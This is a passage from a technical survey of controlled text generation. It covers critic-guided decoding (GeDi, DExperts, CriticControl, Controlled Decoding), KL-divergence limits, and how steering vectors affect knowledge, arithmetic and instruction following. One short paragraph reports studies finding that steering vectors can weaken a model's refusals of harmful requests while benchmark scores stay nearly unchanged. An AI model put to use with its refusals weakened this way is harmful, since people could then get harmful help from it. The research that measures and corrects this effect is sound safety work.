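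A language model gives the probabilities of all possible next tokens in one pass, so two passes, one per label, are enough to score every candidate. Suppose both labels make the text so far equally likely, and "thrilling" has a probability of 0.02 under "positive" and 0.005 under "negative". The critic's score for "thrilling" is then 0.02/0.025, or 0.8. A word such as "cinematic" may be common because the small model learned from film reviews, but if it is equally likely under both labels, it scores 0.5 and gets no advantage. This let Krause and colleagues use a critic trained on film reviews to control the tone of passages from books. With GPT-2 XL as the base model, their method took 0.095 seconds per token, compared with 0.060 without control and 3.116 with the gradient method PPLM.

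GeDi does not follow Bayes' rule strictly. It raises the critic's probability to a power greater than 1, adjusts for the length of the text and removes some low-scoring tokens altogether. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, moved further from the rule and used two separate small language models, an expert trained on text with the attribute and an anti-expert trained on text without it. If p⁺ and p⁻ are their next-token probabilities, the new distribution is

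q(token) ∝ p(token) · (p⁺(token) / p⁻(token))^α

where α sets the strength. If both small models were perfect, the ratio p⁺/p⁻ would be the factor by which the token changes the odds of the attribute, meaning the chance that the text will have it divided by the chance that it won't. A token that raises the probability from 0.6 to 0.8 raises the odds from 1.5 to 4. With α = 1, DExperts thus uses odds where Bayes' rule uses probabilities, and the difference matters when the attribute is already likely. A rise from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the probability by a tenth but multiplies the odds by 11. DExperts therefore keeps pushing hard when the attribute is almost certain, and Liu and colleagues used even higher strengths, 2 for toxicity and 3.2 for sentiment.

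The DExperts paper tested toxicity by having GPT-2 Large continue each of 10,000 harmless openings 25 times. Without control, at least one of the 25 continuations was toxic for 52.0 per cent of openings. GeDi reduced this to 21.7 per cent and DExperts to 12.8. The non-toxic expert alone still reached 46.4 per cent, so most of the reduction came from the contrast between the two small models. Training on about 650 toxic comments was enough for DExperts to roughly match GeDi. DExperts also reduced the share from 51.5 to 11.1 per cent on GPT-3 Ada, through an interface that revealed only the 100 most likely tokens.

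### CriticControl: learning from the end of the text

FUDGE, GeDi and DExperts all learn from labelled text. *Critic-Guided Decoding for Controlled Text Generation* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2023) instead trains the critic on text generated by the base model. Its method, CriticControl, uses the actor-critic structure from reinforcement learning, where an actor chooses actions and a critic estimates how much reward will follow. Usually both learn together, but here the actor is the frozen base model, each action is a token, and only the critic learns.

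In each round of training, the base model completes an opening such as "The issue focused on". A separate classifier, the reward model, then scores how well the finished text fits the attribute. This score is the only reward, so the critic has to learn which earlier tokens made a high score more likely.

It does so by comparing its own successive estimates. If rₜ is the reward at step t, which is zero until the text ends, the temporal-difference error is

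δₜ = rₜ + γ · V(x₁, …, xₜ₊₁) − V(x₁, …, xₜ)

The discount factor γ makes distant rewards count for less. Suppose we ignore it, and the critic's estimate is 0.6 before a token and 0.8 after it. The error is 0.2, which suggests the earlier estimate was too low. But a single error is weak evidence, because another token might have lowered the estimate to 0.4. If the two tokens are equally likely, the errors of 0.2 and −0.2 average to zero, as they should for an accurate critic.

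The training loss combines each error with the later ones:

L = Σₜ (Σᵢ (γλ)ⁱ δₜ₊ᵢ)²

When γ and λ are both 1, the intermediate estimates cancel and the inner sum is the final reward minus V(text so far), so each estimate is compared directly with the outcome, as in FUDGE. When λ is 0, each estimate is compared only with the one a token later, which is less noisy but passes on the critic's mistakes. Kim and colleagues set λ to 0.95 and γ to 0.99, so an error 11 tokens ahead counts about half as much as the current one. This value of γ also shrinks a reward 80 tokens away to 45 per cent of its size. That does little harm when all texts have the same length, because every candidate for the next token is equally far from the end.

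During generation, CriticControl multiplies the base model's probability for a token by

V(text so far and token) / V(text so far)

The denominator is the same for every candidate, so it would cancel during normalization if the critic scored the whole vocabulary. But CriticControl scores only the ten most likely tokens, and the denominator keeps their probabilities on the same scale as those of the unscored tokens. If V were 0.02 for all ten, multiplying by V alone would cut their probabilities to a fiftieth, and after normalization the unscored tokens would be much more likely to be chosen.

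### Why a perfect critic makes sampling exact

Suppose that V is exactly right for every text, finished or unfinished, and that the attribute is a yes-or-no property. The chance of success before a token is the average of the chances after it, weighted by the base model's probabilities:

Σ p(token | text so far) · V(text so far and token) = V(text so far)

Dividing both sides by V(text so far) shows that the reweighted probabilities add up to 1 without any rescaling. The probability of writing a complete text x after a given opening is the product of all the steps:

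q(x) = p(x) · [V(x₁) / V(opening)] · [V(x₁, x₂) / V(x₁)] · … · [V(x) / V(x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)]

Every intermediate V appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so they all cancel:

q(x) = p(x) · V(x) / V(opening)

A finished text either has the attribute or lacks it, so V(x) is 1 or 0. V(opening) is the overall probability of the attribute, p(a). The controlled model therefore writes each text that has the attribute with probability p(x)/p(a) and never writes a text that lacks it. This distribution is p(x | a), the same one that rejection sampling produces, but the controlled model doesn't have to discard any drafts.

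Suppose two possible next tokens, A and B, each have probability 0.5. The text will have the attribute with probability 0.8 if it continues with A and 0.4 if it continues with B. Before the choice, V is 0.5 · 0.8 + 0.5 · 0.4 = 0.6. The weights are 0.8/0.6 = 4/3 for A and 0.4/0.6 = 2/3 for B, so the new probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3. Rejection sampling gives the same result. Of 100 drafts, 50 start with A and 40 of those have the attribute, while 50 start with B and 20 of those have it. So 40 of the 60 usable drafts, or 2/3, start with A.

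The controlled model still samples B a third of the time, although B would lead to failure more than half the time without the critic. This is correct because the critic also reweights every later token, steering the text away from all the failures. Always choosing A would exclude the good texts that begin with B.

In the same example, other rules depart from exact conditioning. Squaring the critic's probability, a mild version of what GeDi does, gives A a probability of 0.8. DExperts with perfect experts would give A a probability of 0.86 with α = 1 and 0.97 with α = 2.

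### What breaks exactness in practice

Real critics make small errors that can add up. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, illustrate this with a base model that writes the letters a, b and c at random and an attribute that forbids c. A perfect critic would produce a and b equally often. If the critic instead overestimates the chance of success by 10 per cent whenever the last letter is an a, the controlled model writes a with probability 1.1/2.1, or 0.524. In a text of 100 letters, this adds about two a's to an expected 50, while chance alone typically shifts the count by five. In a text of 10,000 letters, it adds 238, while chance typically shifts the count by only 50, so nearly every controlled text differs recognisably from the target. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the gap between the two distributions grows at least in proportion to the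 critic's error times the square root of the length, until it reaches a constant level.

The forbidden letter never appears in these texts, so the critic controls the attribute perfectly, but it still distorts everything else about them. A test of attribute relevance would not detect that distortion.

Errors don't build up in this way if the critic's estimates agree with one another, so that each is the average of the estimates one token later. The intermediate terms then cancel as in the proof, and guided decoding samples exactly for a slightly different attribute. Temporal-difference training encourages this agreement. For critics that lack it, Rohatgi and colleagues propose VGB, an algorithm that sometimes deletes the last token instead of adding one, with probabilities that depend on the critic and the base model. If the scores of finished texts are correct, VGB produces those texts in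 the right proportions in the long run, even if the estimates for unfinished texts are imperfect. In tests that included balanced brackets and Python test cases, it matched the target distribution better than simpler sampling methods, but it needs extra steps to delete and rewrite tokens.

CriticControl departs from the proof in other ways too. Kim and colleagues trained the critic on texts sampled at a temperature of 2 to show it more variety, so V predicts outcomes for more random text than the base model normally produces. Their reward model also gives a degree of fit rather than a yes or no, so even a perfect critic would only partly reduce the probability of a text scoring 0.5 relative to better ones.

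A critic that scores only the ten most likely tokens can't promote "thrilling" if it ranks eleventh, or suppress an insult in that position. Sampling only from those ten excludes the insult, but it also excludes "thrilling". Yang and Klein measured the effect of such cut-offs on FUDGE by counting topic words in the output that were not on the critic's own list. They found an average of 0.54 per text with 100 candidates, 0.59 with 200 and 0.61 with 400.

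Greedy choice always takes the token with the highest reweighted probability. With a perfect critic, it never picks a token that makes the attribute impossible, so every text would still end up with the attribute. But it does not preserve the distribution, because it would always choose A in the example and write the same text every time from the same opening.

### What the experiments with CriticControl found

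Kim and colleagues tested critic-guided decoding on three tasks with GPT-2 models. For topics, annotators judged whether 80-token texts were about the requested subject. For sentiment, the base model was a GPT-2 Medium already fine-tuned on film reviews, and they used a classifier to count the positive texts. For toxicity, they used the openings from the DExperts tests. The table gives their main results.

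| Task | Method | Texts with the attribute | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | GPT-2 Medium | 0.16 | 14.06 |
| | PPLM | 0.45 | 62.66 |
| | FUDGE | 0.78 | 69.08 |
| | CriticControl | 0.89 | 17.19 |
| Positive sentiment | GPT-2 Medium, fine-tuned | 0.57 | 11.91 |
| | PPLM | 0.60 | 142.11 |
| | GeDi | 0.84 | 38.94 |
| | CriticControl | 0.90 | 12.97 |
| Toxicity (lower is better) | GPT-2 Large | 0.520 | 11.31 |
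| | GeDi | 0.217 | 60.03 |
| | DExperts | 0.128 | 32.41 |
| | CriticControl | 0.081 | 17.02 |

CriticControl comes first among the controllers in every comparison, but several of the comparisons are uneven. FUDGE's 0.78 comes from Yang and Klein's own study, which used different annotators. The perplexities are even harder to compare. CriticControl's topic texts were generated greedily, with a repetition penalty, and greedy text has low perplexity with or without a critic. When Yang and Klein compared FUDGE with its base model, using the same sampling method for both, perplexity rose only from 37.1 to 40.7, though they measured it with a different reference model.

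The toxicity results have the same problem. Kim and colleagues copied the perplexities of the rival methods from the DExperts study, where the uncontrolled model scored 25.45. They measured 11.31 for the same model with a narrower sampling method. DExperts raised perplexity 27 per cent above its baseline and CriticControl raised it 50 per cent above its own, which reverses the ranking in the table. The toxicity figures may not be comparable either. The DExperts study counted an opening as toxic if any of 25 continuations was toxic, while Kim and colleagues describe scoring 10,000 sentences. If that means one sentence per opening, CriticControl's test was much easier.

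Direct comparisons by human annotators avoid these problems. The annotators read two continuations of the same opening and chose the better one or called them equal. The figures are the percentages of pairs in which they preferred CriticControl, saw no difference, or preferred the other method.

| Task and other method | Attribute | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Topic, GPT-2 Medium | 59 / 23 / 18 | 36 / 35 / 29 |
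| Topic, FUDGE | 53 / 15 / 32 | 46 / 20 / 34 |
| Sentiment, fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium | 41 / 23 / 36 | 38 / 18 / 44 |
| Sentiment, GeDi | 35 / 30 / 35 | 42 / 26 / 32 |
| Toxicity, GPT-2 Large | 45 / 17 / 37 | 39 / 24 / 37 |
| Toxicity, DExperts | 50 / 14 / 35 | 48 / 22 / 30 |

CriticControl's advantages over FUDGE on topics and over DExperts on toxicity hold up well with human annotators. On sentiment, it led GeDi by 0.90 to 0.84 according to the classifier, but the two tied with annotators. Kim and colleagues suggest that people find it hard to say which of two positive texts is more positive. This could explain the tie, but it is a less convincing explanation for why annotators preferred CriticControl to the uncontrolled model by only 41 to 36 per cent, since the classifier rated just 57 per cent of that model's texts as positive. With 200 pairs, a gap of that size would often arise by chance.

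A more likely reason is that the same classifier scored the texts and provided the reward for training the critic. The critic could therefore learn to exploit any quirk of the classifier, such as giving higher scores to texts with certain words. The words the critic promoted most for positive sentiment included "stylish", but also "local" and "title", which have no obvious positive meaning.

The detoxification critic promoted words from science and technology, such as "application" and "Apps". Kim and colleagues explain that a factual subject leaves less opportunity for insults. Exact conditioning could also shift the subject, because p(x | a) assigns more probability to content that tends to accompany the attribute. A user who wants polite text about the original subject has to include that subject in the requirement.

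A general reward model lets the critic handle new topics. Kim and colleagues trained the critic on seven topics, with the topic as an input. The reward came from a classifier that judges whether any text fits any label. On topics not used in training, such as food and music, annotators found 73 per cent of texts relevant. The method also worked with GPT-2 models of other sizes, and success rates ranged from 0.85 for the smallest to 0.94 for the largest.

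### Controlled Decoding: a different rule for the same critic

A critic can also serve a different goal from exact conditioning. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, start from a trade-off between reward and closeness to the base model. At each step, they look for the next-token distribution q that maximises

J(q) = λ · [Σ q(z) V(z) − V(text so far)] − KL(q ‖ p)

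Here z runs over the candidate tokens, V(z) is the expected reward after choosing z, p is the base model's distribution and λ sets how much the reward matters. To find the maximum, define

q*(z) = p(z) · exp(λV(z)) / Z

where Z is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives λV(z) = ln q*(z) − ln p(z) + ln Z. Substituting this into J cancels the terms with ln p(z) and leaves

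J(q) = ln Z − λ · V(text so far) − KL(q ‖ q*)

Only the last term depends on q. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the best choice is q = q*. This means multiplying each token's probability by exp(λV).

In the example with tokens A and B, λ = 5 gives weights of e⁴ = 54.6 and e² = 7.4, so A has a probability of 0.88 instead of the exact 0.67. Setting λ to 1.73 would reproduce the exact result here, but no single value does so everywhere, because exact conditioning depends on the ratio of the two estimates, while the exponential rule depends on their difference. If the attribute is rare and the estimates are 0.02 and 0.01, exact conditioning makes A twice as likely as B, while λ = 5 makes it only 1.05 times as likely. The exponential rule also never gives a token zero weight. If a last word ruins the text, its V is 0 and exact conditioning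 excludes it, but λ = 5 only makes it 148 times less likely relative to a word with V = 1.

V assumes that the base model writes the rest of the text without control. The rule therefore optimises each token as if it were the last one to be controlled. Mudgal and colleagues acknowledge that this is more restrictive than optimising the whole text.

They trained critics in two ways. The first follows FUDGE and compares each estimate with the final reward of a text that the base model wrote. They prove that, under certain conditions, this training approaches the same solution as training on the true V. The critic has to learn from the base model's own texts because a critic trained on human reviews predicts how people would finish a review, rather than how the model would. The second, CD-Q, replaces the final reward with the average of the critic's estimates over all possible next tokens. In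 the example, the target before the choice is 0.6, whereas a single finished text would give 0 or 1. When the reward was response length, CD-Q's estimates were much less noisy.

Mudgal and colleagues also developed a block-wise form. The base model writes K alternative blocks of M tokens, the critic selects the best one, and generation continues from there. If each block were a single token and K were 4, the method would choose A unless all four draws were B, so A would have a probability of 15/16. With longer blocks, the critic makes fewer choices, each based on more text. The base model writes every block, so the critic can't assemble an odd phrase token by token.

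The experiments used a small version of Google's PaLM 2. When the goal was longer responses, block-wise control with 6 candidates did about as well as writing 50 complete responses and keeping the longest. In conversations, the goal was a more helpful and harmless response, as judged by a larger model. Token-by-token control improved these responses little and block-wise control improved them substantially, but choosing among complete responses worked best. Longer blocks, up to the 32-token maximum tested, gave a better balance between quality and closeness to the base model. The critics also worked on two larger PaLM 2 models without being retrained.

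### How accurate can a critic be?

For a finished text there is nothing left to predict, so a perfect critic would match its reward model. The two critics of Mudgal and colleagues fell short of this. Given pairs of complete responses, they agreed with human preferences about 63 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for the reward model. Length was easier to predict, which may explain why controlling it worked so much better.

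Mathematics allows a stricter test, because a program can check the final answer. *Start Classifying* (2026) measured critics on partial solutions to competition problems and estimated the true chance of success from 256 continuations of each. The critics were meant to help train the language model, but the same measurement applies to any critic that predicts success. A standard critic, trained to minimise squared error, was overconfident when the solution was likely to fail. A second critic, trained by classification to spread its prediction over 101 possible values, had a Brier score (the average squared error of a predicted probability) that was 19.4 per cent lower. Where the true chance of success was above zero but below one half, the score fell from 0.296 to 0.121.

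Such overconfidence affects the two weighting rules differently. Suppose two tokens have true chances of 0.1 and 0.2, and the critic reports 0.4 and 0.5. The ratio falls from 2 to 1.25, so CriticControl would steer too weakly. The difference is still 0.1, so Controlled Decoding would steer as intended. If the critic doubled both estimates instead, the ratio would stay the same but the difference would double, so Controlled Decoding would steer twice as hard as it should.

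Some recent systems work without numerical estimates. In *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026) studied agents that solve computer tasks by issuing commands. At each turn, the agent's model proposed four or eight actions, and an off-the-shelf language model picked one. This resembles block-wise control with one action per block. With eight proposals, the success rate of Qwen3.6-35B rose from 47.5 to 55.2 per cent. The larger K2-Horizon-375B rose from 73.3 to 77.9 per cent with four proposals and gained nothing further with eight.

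The method used 3.6 to 8.7 times as many tokens as the agent alone. The models that made the choices were also stronger than the agents and could solve more than 80 per cent of the tasks by themselves, so we can't tell from these results whether a model could guide itself equally well, or whether a weaker critic would help at all.

Bhandari and colleagues show in theory that a critic can improve an agent without being accurate everywhere. The guided agent's actions only have to be at least as good, on average across the situations it encounters, as those it would have taken without the critic. A critic can therefore make frequent mistakes and still help, as long as the benefit of its good choices outweighs the harm from those mistakes.

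## How much of the base model's behaviour survives the control?

Researchers often say that a controller preserves the base model because the weights stay frozen, but "preserves" can mean three things. A controller is reversible if removing it restores the original model exactly. It stays close if the controlled model's texts follow nearly the same probability distribution as the base model's. It spares other abilities if, while it is active, the model still recalls facts, does arithmetic and follows instructions as well as before.

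Prefixes, activation edits, critics and PriorControl are all reversible by construction. LatentOps is not, because it changes the embedding layer. Strictly, reversibility applies only when the model starts a new text. If someone removes a prefix or an activation edit halfway through, the stored keys and values still reflect it until the model recomputes them, and the words already written remain. Closeness to the base model is guaranteed by construction only for exact conditioning with a perfect critic and for methods that choose among a limited number of drafts. No kind of controller is guaranteed to preserve the model's other abilities.

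A control method that can be undone is easily mistaken for one that preserves the model's abilities. *ReasonCACHE* (2026), which trains prefixes for reasoning, reports that fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on mathematics substantially lowered its scores on three tests of general knowledge and common sense. The paper leaves prefixes out of this comparison because removing them restores the original scores. This is true, but someone using the prefix for mathematics also needs to know how the model answers other questions with the prefix in place.

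### The smallest change that always gives the attribute

Exact conditioning has a divergence of −ln p(a), and no controller that always delivers the attribute can do better. To prove this, let q be any distribution whose texts all have the attribute a. For each of these texts, p(x) = p(a) · p(x | a), so

ln(q(x) / p(x)) = ln(q(x) / p(x | a)) − ln p(a)

Averaging both sides over the texts that q produces gives

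KL(q ‖ p) = KL(q ‖ p(x | a)) − ln p(a)

The last term is the same for every q, and the KL divergence on the right is zero, its minimum, only when q equals p(x | a). The conditioned distribution is therefore closer to the base model than any other distribution whose texts always have the attribute. Its distance from the base model is 0.51 nats if 60 per cent of the base model's texts already have the attribute, and 4.61 nats if only 1 per cent do.

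*A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (2020) used this idea of the nearest distribution to define controlled generation. It also allowed partial shares, for example that every text is about sport and half of them mention a female character. To raise the share of texts with an attribute from s to r, a controller needs a divergence of at least

r · ln(r / s) + (1 − r) · ln((1 − r) / (1 − s))

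For a given share of texts with the attribute, the controlled model's KL divergence from the base model is smallest if it keeps the base model's relative odds among the texts with the attribute, and also among those without it. Raising the share from 60 to 90 per cent gives a minimum divergence of 0.9 · ln 1.5 + 0.1 · ln 0.25 = 0.23 nats. Raising it to 100 per cent adds another 0.28 nats, so the last ten points add more divergence than the first thirty.

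A controller can deliver the attribute every time and still change the base model's distribution much more than necessary. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) discusses a model that must never write the word "bad". Blocking the word at each step and rescaling the other probabilities achieves this, but does not give the acceptable distribution closest to the base model's. Suppose the base model starts with A or B equally often, then writes "bad" 90 per cent of the time after A and 10 per cent after B, and otherwise writes "fine". Half of its texts are acceptable, and 90 per cent of those start with B, but blocking "bad" leaves A and B equally common. The resulting distribution has a KL divergence of 1.20 nats from the base model, compared with a minimum of 0.69.

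Rejection sampling from the base model enforces the attribute with the least possible change to the model's behaviour, but it is slow. Kim, Thonet and colleagues prove, under the standard assumption that P ≠ NP, that no efficient token-by-token model can match this target distribution exactly in every case. They propose shifting the model towards the attribute by prompting or training, then rejecting the drafts that still lack it. Every accepted text then has the attribute, and the closer the shifted model is to the target, the fewer drafts are rejected and the less the result is distorted. In their experiments, prompting alone seemed to capture less of the target's diversity than training did.

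Even the nearest distribution can damage an unrelated ability. Suppose the base model answers 70 per cent of questions correctly and 60 per cent of its answers are cheerful. Between 50 and 100 per cent of the cheerful answers could be correct, depending on how the two properties overlap. If only 1 per cent of answers are cheerful, that share could be anywhere from 0 to 100 per cent. Staying close to the base model therefore offers much protection only when the attribute is already common.

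### Why prefixes and activation edits have no built-in limit

The usual training loss for a prefix does not penalise departures from the base model's own distribution. A prefix trained on positive film reviews can therefore make a text about gardening read like a film review.

Cheng and Amo Alonso choose the shortest activation edit that satisfies the probe, but an edit's length in activation space poorly predicts its effect on the text. Suppose there are only two possible next tokens, both equally likely. Raising both scores by 0.5 leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the softmax ignores a shift common to all tokens. Raising one score by 0.5 and lowering the other by 0.5 changes the scores by the same length, but it makes the probabilities 0.73 and 0.27, which is 0.11 nats from the original.

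In *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use this difference to limit the edit during the search. They add a vector to the last activation, just before the matrix that produces the scores. For small edits, the divergence at one token is about half the variance of the score changes, with tokens weighted by the base model's probabilities. In the example, this estimate is 0.125 nats. The method searches for vectors that raise a reward, and subtracts from that reward a penalty based on the estimated divergence.

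On four models with about 1 to 14 billion weights, the method produced the highest-reward responses in six of seven combinations of model and task. Its responses were about as diverse and coherent as those obtained by choosing the best of several unmodified drafts. The penalty discourages large changes but does not forbid them, and the estimate becomes unreliable as the edits grow. Other safeguards of this kind include PPLM's KL penalty and the KL constraint that *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression* (2025) uses to scale a steering vector.

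Small changes also add up, because a text's total divergence is the sum of the average divergences at each token. An edit that adds 0.05 nats per token adds 5 nats over 100 tokens, which is more than the minimum divergence needed for an attribute found in one text in a hundred.

Choosing among drafts limits how far the output can diverge from the base model. If the base model writes K complete drafts and a critic picks one, the divergence is at most ln K − (K − 1)/K, a formula that Mudgal and colleagues use to compare methods. This is 0.64 nats for four drafts and 2.93 for fifty, however poor the critic. With block-wise control, the limit applies to each block, so a text of 128 tokens written in blocks of 32, with four candidates for each, can diverge by at most 2.5 nats. With single-token blocks, the limit would be 81 nats, too loose to be useful.

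For the other methods, someone with access to the probabilities can measure the divergence by averaging ln q(x) − ln p(x) over controlled texts, then subtract the minimum divergence needed to reach the same share of texts with the attribute. If a prefix raises the share of positive texts from 60 to 90 per cent and the measured divergence is 5 nats, about 4.8 nats came from changes that the attribute did not require. This calculation would reveal the bias of the critic that never allowed a forbidden letter but slightly favoured the letter a. Its unnecessary divergence grows from 0.11 nats over 100 letters to 11 nats over 10,000. The calculation is harder for sentence latent spaces, because many vectors can lead to the same text.

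Mudgal and colleagues use KL divergence as a proxy for lost capabilities and focus on values below 10 nats, because models noticeably overfit to the reward above that. KL divergence can indicate damage, but researchers have to test an ability directly to know whether the model has lost it.

### Low perplexity is weak evidence

Papers report perplexity more often than KL divergence, but a low value can come from a loss of variety. If the base model is also the reference model, the average surprise of a controlled text, −ln p(x), splits into two parts:

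average surprise = H(q) + KL(q ‖ p)

Here H(q) is the entropy of the controlled distribution, which is high when the texts vary a lot and zero when they are all the same. A controller can therefore lower perplexity by making its output less varied, even as it moves away from the base model. Suppose the base model gives three next tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. Its own samples have a perplexity of 2.83. A controller that always picks the first token has a perplexity of 2, although its output never varies and it is 0.69 nats from the base model.

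Repetition within a text has the same effect. Suppose the reference model gives each of the first four words a probability of 1/20. The text then repeats those four words four times, and the model gives each repeated word a probability of 0.9. The perplexity of the 20 words is about 2, compared with 20 for a text without repetition in which every word has a probability of 1/20. PriorControl likewise had its lowest perplexity at the setting that produced the least varied texts. A perplexity well below that of the base model's own samples is therefore a sign that the control has changed the model's behaviour.

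### Knowledge and reasoning under steering vectors

Moderate steering often causes little loss of factual knowledge. This is commonly tested with MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. Braun cites tests in which steering vectors at strengths of +1 and −1 lowered the score by only a couple of points, while large strengths made open-ended text worse. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found losses of 1 to 3 points across eleven strengths. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) steered models towards "evil" and found that MMLU scores fell as the strength increased. Strengths are hard to compare between studies because the vectors differ in length.

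Losses were much larger in other experiments. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) tested Auto Steer, a tool from the company Goodfire that edits several interpretable features of the activations at once. They asked two Llama models 171 MMLU questions while steering towards 14 styles, such as "concise" or "humorous", and had the models write out their reasoning. Accuracy fell from 64.1 to 46.3 per cent on the model with 8 billion weights and from 85.5 to 73.4 per cent on the one with 70 billion. On the smaller model, coherence fell from 4.57 to 2.24 out of 5. Asking for the style in the prompt did not lower accuracy, though it also changed the style less.

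The loss of accuracy depended heavily on the style. The smaller model answered 60.8 per cent of questions correctly when steered to be concise but only 24.7 per cent when steered to be educational, about the same as guessing among four options. Answers without the required tag counted as wrong, so part of the loss may come from garbled text rather than missing knowledge.

Steering can harm calculation even more. In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained vectors that make a model include a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in its answers. They applied each vector to one layer, with a strength learned in training, and averaged the results over 50 concepts. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on short versions of MMLU and GSM8K, a test of arithmetic reasoning.

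| Model and test | No control | Written instruction | Vector at every token | Vector at four prompt tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, MMLU | 54.0 | 53.7 | 41.5 | 52.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B, GSM8K | 79.0 | 61.0 | 10.7 | 50.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B, MMLU | 74.0 | 62.1 | 54.2 | 55.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B, GSM8K | 93.0 | 88.6 | 8.6 | 68.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, MMLU | 74.0 | 63.8 | 41.1 | 58.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, GSM8K | 97.0 | 93.4 | 6.6 | 78.2 |

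Editing every token nearly destroyed the models' ability to solve arithmetic problems, and the largest model was affected no less than the smallest. One likely reason is that the model has to write several steps, and an error in one carries over to the next. Some of the loss comes from having to mention a bridge during a calculation, which is distracting however the request reaches the model. The written instruction also lowered every score, though usually by much less. Steering toward a positive tone would presumably interfere less with arithmetic.

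The last column shows a remedy in which Bao and colleagues edited only the first two and last two tokens of the prompt, so the vector affected the answer only through the stored keys and values. This preserved much of the accuracy but weakened the control on the smaller models. On the arithmetic prompts, which averaged about 1,000 tokens, a combined score for concept, relevance and fluency fell from 0.66 to 0.36 out of 2 on Gemma-2-2B. On Qwen2.5-32B the score rose from 0.75 to 1.04, so the remedy improved both accuracy and control on that model.

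Successful control does not always reduce a model's other abilities. In *FaithSteer-BENCH*, Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested four kinds of steering vector, each fixed at the strength that gave the best control in a calibration run. Contrastive activation addition often left Llama models' scores on general tests nearly unchanged. Vectors based on principal components, the directions in which activations vary most, caused larger losses. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, one of these vectors also lowered accuracy from 58 to 28 per cent on the hallucination task it was meant to improve.

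### Instructions, refusals and other behaviour

A controlled model can also write fluent text that strays from the request. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 methods on two Gemma-2 models. An automated judge scored each answer from 0 to 2 for how clearly it expressed a concept, its relevance to the instruction and its fluency. The table gives some of the changes on the 2-billion-weight model, relative to no control.

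| Method | Concept | Relevance | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored written instruction | +0.96 | −0.11 | −0.01 |
| Difference between average activations | +0.31 | −0.27 | −0.26 |
| Learned vector with adaptive strength, all layers | +1.31 | −0.48 | −0.07 |

The adaptive vector gave the strongest control and hardly affected fluency, but it reduced relevance seven times as much as fluency, so checking only whether the text read well would miss most of the damage. The side effects tended to grow when vectors trained on English were applied to prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish. For the difference-between-averages vector, the loss of relevance rose from 0.27 to 0.61. Weak steering sometimes improved other abilities, and reversing the vector removed or reversed these gains, which suggests that the gains came from the vector's particular direction rather than from disturbing the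 model in general.

Knowledge tests can miss changes in what a model refuses to do. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found that steering can weaken refusals of harmful requests while scores on MMLU and on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, typically change by less than 5 per cent. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) describes a learned correction that removes part of this effect and mostly keeps general test scores within a few points of the original vector's.

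Steering one behaviour often changes others. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three models with 4 to 12 billion weights and scored the results for 67 behaviours. They kept the steering strength below the point at which text degenerated. Each vector still changed about 22 to 33 behaviours besides its target, typically by 0.20 to 0.25 points on a scale from 1 to 4 over the full range of strengths. Random vectors changed scores by only about 0.007.

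Much of this followed one pattern, with models becoming either more elaborate or more terse across many behaviours at once. Differences in length alone accounted for at most 19 per cent of the effects. Using only the vector and the unsteered model, Ong and colleagues also correctly predicted whether a major side effect would strengthen or weaken a behaviour in 68 to 78 per cent of cases. A vector's similarity to the refusal direction did not predict its effect on refusals, so low similarity is no evidence that steering will leave them intact.

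### Intervening only when needed

LiSeCo edits only activations outside the allowed range, but this rule is only as reliable as the probe, because a false alarm triggers an edit to harmless text. The rule also does not limit the damage when an edit is necessary. The adaptive vector in the table above also varies its strength from token to token, and it still lost 0.48 points of relevance. However, its task was to add a concept to every answer, so it had few chances to leave the activations unchanged.

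A soft prompt can be left out of requests that don't need it, but its effect while active still needs testing. In *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained separate soft prompts of 256 vectors for mathematics, code, science and instruction following on a frozen model with 4 billion weights. With all four active, the model averaged 56.6 on six tests outside those areas, compared with 53.5 for a method that trains the same skills into the weights. These prompts teach skills, so the result may not apply to prompts for tone or topic.

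The prompts also affected skills that other prompts targeted. With the weights unchanged, adding the code prompt lowered the instruction-following score from 66.7 to 64.6, and adding the mathematics prompt then raised it to 68.4.

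## Why do attributes weaken one another when they are controlled together?

The soft prompts that Zhang and colleagues combined affected one another only slightly, but tone and topic can interfere with each other far more. In one test, contrastive prefixes for business news produced the right topic 93.5 per cent of the time when they controlled only topic, but 41.7 per cent of the time when the text also had to be positive and non-toxic.

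Attributes may weaken one another because texts that combine them are rare, which leaves the controllers with few or no examples to learn from. The controllers may instead interfere with one another inside the model, even when the combination is common.

Two attributes can be controlled together without weakening each other, even if few texts have both. Suppose 30 per cent of the base model's texts are positive, 10 per cent are about business and 1 per cent are both. Exact conditioning would keep only that 1 per cent, so every text would still have both attributes. The output would differ more from the base model's, by 4.6 nats, compared with 1.2 for positive texts and 2.3 for business texts. Combining attributes is harder with trained controllers because their labelled data usually cover one aspect at a time. The sentiment labels typically come from film reviews and the topic labels from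 news reports, so the examples labelled "positive" praise films and none praises a company.

### When the average of two attributes lands in an empty region

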